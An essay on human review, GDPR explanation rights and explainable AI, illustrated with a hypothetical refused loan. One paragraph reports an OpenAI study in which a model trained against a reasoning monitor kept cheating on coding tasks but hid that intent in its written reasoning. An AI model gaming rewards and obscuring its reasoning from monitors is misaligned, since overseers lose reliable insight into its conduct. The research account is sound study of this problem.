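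The example closest to Article 22 comes from Poland, where job centres used an algorithm to profile unemployed people. Staff could correct its results but rarely did. Their handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves.

The Polish case shows that Hansen's two goals can conflict, because the log that made decisions traceable also discouraged people from changing them. One solution is to ask reviewers for a reason whether they accept or reject the result, so that accepting it is no longer the safe choice. The Dutch authority comes close to this in saying that reviewers should be able to justify either decision.

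These studies show that reviewers defer to machines under poor conditions, but not how many errors a reviewer with enough time and authority would catch. More overrides are not necessarily better, because people can also distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, and they bring their own prejudices.

The Dutch authority answers the sceptic by specifying conditions for human intervention. Reviewers need the power to reject the result, in practice as well as on paper, and must not fear punishment for an honest mistake. They also need enough time. A clerk who has to clear 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which leaves little time to read the attachments. The authority sets no minimum because the time needed depends on the decision.

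Reviewers also need information, including facts the algorithm did not have. An algorithm may flag an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address, or misread an amount as enormous because of a misplaced comma. A reviewer who sees only the same data, or only a score of 0.5 without context, will have difficulty noticing such errors. But too much data can overwhelm reviewers, and whatever they see first tends to anchor their judgment. The authority therefore suggests letting reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer.

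Organisations can test whether human review works. The simplest measure is how often reviewers reject the result, but this reveals little by itself. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 people, 80 of them wrongly, and reviewers overturn 30 refusals. The rejection rate is 3 per cent, but the bank cannot tell from it whether those 30 were among the 80. The authority also recommends planting deliberately false results. If the bank plants 50 false refusals and reviewers catch ten, then at the same rate they would catch only 16 of the 80 real errors. This is an estimate, since planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, but it would show the bank that its review is failing.

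Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions design requirements. Providers of high-risk systems must build them so that humans can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The last two are techniques from Hansen's list. Article 14 does not give a refused applicant the right to a review, which still has to come from the GDPR or national law. A compromise text that the member states' representatives confirmed in May 2026 delays these duties to December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

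The Dutch authority published its final guidance in July 2025. Some respondents to the consultation had described certain algorithms as virtually impossible for reviewers to follow, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. In the consultation document, the authority had already conceded that a reviewer without insight into the algorithm would essentially have to assess the whole case again. For a loan, a clerk can do this by reading payslips and bank statements without knowing how the model weighed them, but the bank then loses much of the time it saved by automating.

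## How her position compares with research on explainable AI

A loan officer who can't see how a model weighed an application has to judge the case from scratch. Research on explainable AI tries to give her and the applicant information they can use to assess the model's output.

One approach uses only models that people can read, such as a points scheme, which need no separate explanation. The other keeps an opaque model and adds a second program to produce an explanation afterwards, usually by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. Researchers call this a post hoc explanation.

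Opaque models are common because they often predict better. In *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence*, Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2020) describe a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and write that even experts can hardly trace an advanced neural network step by step. But when a decision rests on a few figures, a simple formula may predict almost as well. Hansen's 2015 talks don't discuss either approach. Her definition of transparency seems to favour readable models, because it requires that people can understand the processing itself, and a post hoc explanation only summarises the model's behaviour.

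### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who reaches 450:

score = 300 + 5 × income in thousands of euros − 40 × missed payments

An applicant earns 38,000 euros and has two missed payments on file. Her score is 300 + 190 − 80 = 410, so the bank refuses her.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. The applicant is 40 points short, and either one fewer missed payment or an income of 46,000 euros would have brought her to exactly 450. To determine which change is smaller, someone has to decide how many euros of income are equivalent to one missed payment. Whoever builds the explanation tool makes that choice, and it matters to the applicant because she can look for a better-paid job but can't undo a payment she missed last year.

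Now suppose she missed only one payment, and a credit agency reported the other by mistake. With correct data she would have scored 450 and got the loan. It is still true that the bank would have approved her with one fewer missed payment, but this counterfactual doesn't show that the entry is wrong. She may become suspicious if the bank tells her it counted two missed payments, but someone has to check the entry and its source in the bank's records to be sure. Even then, the refusal stands until someone corrects the entry, runs the score again and replaces the decision.

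Explanation, reconstruction and intervention are therefore separate tasks. An explanation shows how the outcome depends on the data. Reconstruction establishes which data and which version of the model produced a particular outcome, and intervention changes that outcome. Explainable AI deals with the first task. Hansen's concept of transparency includes the first two, and her concept of intervenability is the third. A bank could explain every credit score accurately and still have no procedure for correcting one. A clerk could also reverse a loan refusal after reading the applicant's payslips, without explaining or reconstructing the original decision.

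Hansen mentions a tool that would help with part of this, the Data Track from the European research project PrimeLife. It gives users a history of what they have disclosed, so that they can more easily request access, correction or erasure. It would show our applicant the income she had given the bank, but not the false missed payment, because that came from someone else.

### Whether the law requires an explanation

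The GDPR mentions an explanation of an automated decision only in Recital 71, which is not binding. Its binding articles require controllers to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017 lawyers and philosophers began to debate whether this requirement amounted to a right to an explanation.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR did not create a right to an explanation. They said lawmakers had left the explanation out of the binding text, and the articles promised only general information about how a system works, which a controller can give before any decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it must at least enable people to use their rights under the GDPR. Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency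 you can trust*, also thought the wording came very close to an explanation, but found it unclear how much detail the law demanded.

On the first reading, the bank could send the refused applicant a notice that income raises the score and missed payments lower it. On the second, it would have to tell her enough about her own case to dispute the refusal, such as the number of missed payments it had counted.

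In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a controller must explain about an automated decision, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month (C-203/22). An Austrian operator had turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must also enable them to challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted by datenschutz notizen, lets people require the controller "to explain" the procedure, although the article it interprets refers only to information.

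The ruling largely vindicates Selbst and Powles. It also brings the law closer to explainable AI, because the court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed with Chris Russell. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, so if the bank sent our applicant its formula without her figures, she would probably still be entitled to more information.

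A company that cites trade secrets must now submit the information it wants to protect to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An authority such as Hansen's may therefore have to read material that the applicant never sees. The court also ruled out national laws that generally deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

Some German regulators had acted before the court ruled. In 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to give a customer comprehensible reasons why its automated system had rejected a credit card application, according to the city's notice *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, the bank was Deutsche Kreditbank and the customer had a good credit history and a high income. The database lists Article 22(3),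 which contains the right to contest a decision, among the provisions the authority cited.

Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine, €492,000, on a financial company that had rejected several creditworthy customers' card applications and then failed to explain why. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and improved its procedures. Both fines were for missing explanations. Such a fine does not reverse a refusal, so a customer who still wants the card needs someone to reconsider the application.

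The right confirmed in C-203/22 applies to automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

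The delay to the Act's high-risk rules is now final, and they will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the regulation containing the delay entered into force on 27 July 2026. Loan applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 until the high-risk rules apply.

### Whether explanations match the model

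The court requires a description of the procedure "actually applied", but a post hoc explanation can differ from what the model does. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the two match. Faithfulness is easy to check for the loan formula because anyone can redo the sum.

A true explanation can also mislead. Suppose the bank switches to an opaque model that behaves like the old formula but deducts another 40 points for certain postcodes. An applicant from one of these areas who earns 38,000 euros and has missed one payment scores 410. A tool that varies only income and missed payments might report that she would have got the loan with 8,000 euros more. That is correct, but she would also have got it with her present income if she had lived in a nearby postcode without the deduction. An auditor can discover this by changing the postcode and running the model again, provided the bank has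 kept that version. Good records are therefore useful for testing explanations as well as reconstructing decisions.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can write plausible reasons for almost anything. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model during training when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed its intention, so its reasoning looked better but was a poorer guide to what it did.

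The experiment concerned coding, not decisions about people, so it doesn't show how often explanations of credit decisions are wrong. The mechanism is still a concern, because if regulators judge explanations by how they read, a bank can satisfy them by improving the text without changing the model. An authority that asked a chatbot to justify a refusal also couldn't be sure that the reasons it received had played any part in the outcome.

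Bringas Colmenarejo (2025), in *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information*, examined a different problem, namely whether explanations are any use under the GDPR. Her thesis draws on a study in which legal experts and practitioners assessed three post hoc methods, with examples of people whom a model had classed as good or bad creditors. Applied to our first applicant, the methods would work roughly like this:

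- **SHAP** divides the difference between her score and the average among the inputs. If the average applicant earned 50,000 euros and had missed half a payment, the average score would be 530, which is 120 more than hers. SHAP would attribute 60 points of the gap to her income and 60 to her missed payments.
- **DiCE** lists several different counterfactuals. It could show her both an income of 46,000 euros and a record with one missed payment.
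- **LORE** states a rule that covers her case, such as "income below 46,000 and at least two missed payments: refuse", together with a change that would lead to approval.

All three outputs are correct, but they suggest different next steps. She can't learn from SHAP what would have been enough, or from DiCE how she compares with other applicants. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues reported in a 2025 article on the same study that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. An explanation can therefore pass the technical test of faithfulness and still not help its intended users.

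### Different audiences and tests

Explainable AI and Hansen's protection goals overlap most in what Felzmann and colleagues call retrospective transparency, the ability to trace how and why a system reached a particular decision. Otherwise they differ a good deal:

| | Explainable AI | Hansen's two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show how inputs affect an output | Let people understand, reconstruct and change the processing |
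| Object | Mainly the model | Data, model, organisation and legal basis |
| Audience | Often developers and users, sometimes the people affected | Data subjects, controllers and supervisory authorities |
| Test of success | The explanation matches the model, and its audience understands it | Someone can reconstruct a real decision and change it |

Research on explainable AI has paid less attention to the people affected by decisions than one might expect. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) cites a review of more than 100 texts that found 28 different things people wanted from explanations. The ability of people subject to a decision to influence its outcome was not among them. Felzmann and colleagues (2019) likewise found little research on what users expect from transparency, and no clear evidence that it benefits them, because its effects depend so much on the setting.

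Hansen also saw a gap in her own field, noting that privacy engineers had proposed far fewer techniques for intervenability than for data minimisation. Intervenability is hard to formalise and measure without a running system and clear responsibilities. It also has no single fixed solution, since the process has to continue throughout a system's life. In her Stockholm talk, Hansen said that other approaches to privacy engineering neglected transparency as well, and she called for research across disciplines.

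Her reasons help explain why explainable AI has been easier to study than intervention. A researcher with a public data set can generate 10,000 counterfactuals in an afternoon and measure how small the changes are. To study intervention, the researcher needs a bank willing to open its files, clerks who are deciding real cases and enough time to see which refusals they reverse. The Dutch authority's idea of planting false results in a reviewer's caseload does give researchers at least one number to measure, but a good result at one bank may not apply to another where managers treat overrides differently.

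### Explanation, accountability and contesting

Hansen lists accountability as another word for transparency. Felzmann and colleagues disagree, and their view is more convincing. They adopt a definition of accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. Transparency provides information for this, but it can't supply the judgment or the consequences.

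The loan formula shows the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. Our first applicant may understand that each missed payment lowers her score by 40 points without knowing why the figure is 40. At 20 points each, she would have scored 450 and got the loan. A counterfactual takes the weights as given, so it can't help her dispute them. Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019 partly for this reason. Controllers would have to justify in advance why they need certain data to draw a conclusion about someone, and show that their methods are accurate.

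In *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, Smith (2025) argues more broadly against relying on individual explanations. When several public bodies and companies build a system together, it may be impossible to tell who is responsible for an error, and trade secrets can hide what each of them did. An explanation of why one person was denied benefits may also fail to reveal a bias that affects thousands. Smith adds that paperwork can become a substitute for complying with the law. Her article is an opinion piece and doesn't test a particular system. She does not dismiss transparency altogether, but her objections are much stronger against explanations of single outputs than against Hansen's definition, which includes the organisational and legal setting.

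Intervenability provides part of what is missing, because a supervisory authority can order changes and people can go to court. Shared responsibility remains a problem, since a bank can't correct a rented model if the supplier refuses to cooperate.

The argument that people need an explanation to contest a decision starts from the difficulty of questioning a result when nobody can point to where the process went wrong. Vaassen writes that this makes mistaken decisions more likely to go unchallenged. Without an explanation, the applicant wrongly recorded as having missed a payment might send in payslips when she needed to dispute the credit agency's entry.

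This makes explanation very useful for contesting a decision, but not strictly necessary. Vaassen himself accepts that a second decision-maker, human or machine, could check an opaque system's results. If a clerk works through the full application again and finds the error, the applicant gets her loan without learning how the model worked.

Vaassen's own argument for explanations is that people need them to plan. Even if an algorithm were perfectly fair and reliable, he argues, people who didn't know what it took into account could not prepare for the decisions that shape their lives. Someone who knows the bank's formula can wait until she earns 46,000 euros before applying. A right to have a refusal reviewed is no substitute, because she needs the information before she applies. Hansen also appeals to the "self-determined development of the individual", but she uses it to support intervenability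 and draws no conclusion about explanations.

One objection is that this holds machines to a higher standard than people, since nobody asks for brain scans of an appointments committee. Vaassen replies that applicants do expect to hear something like "your references were unconvincing", and that AI systems can meet a similar standard without anyone understanding every detail of how they work. Our first applicant would need to know only that the bank had counted two missed payments and that it required an income of 46,000 euros from applicants with two.
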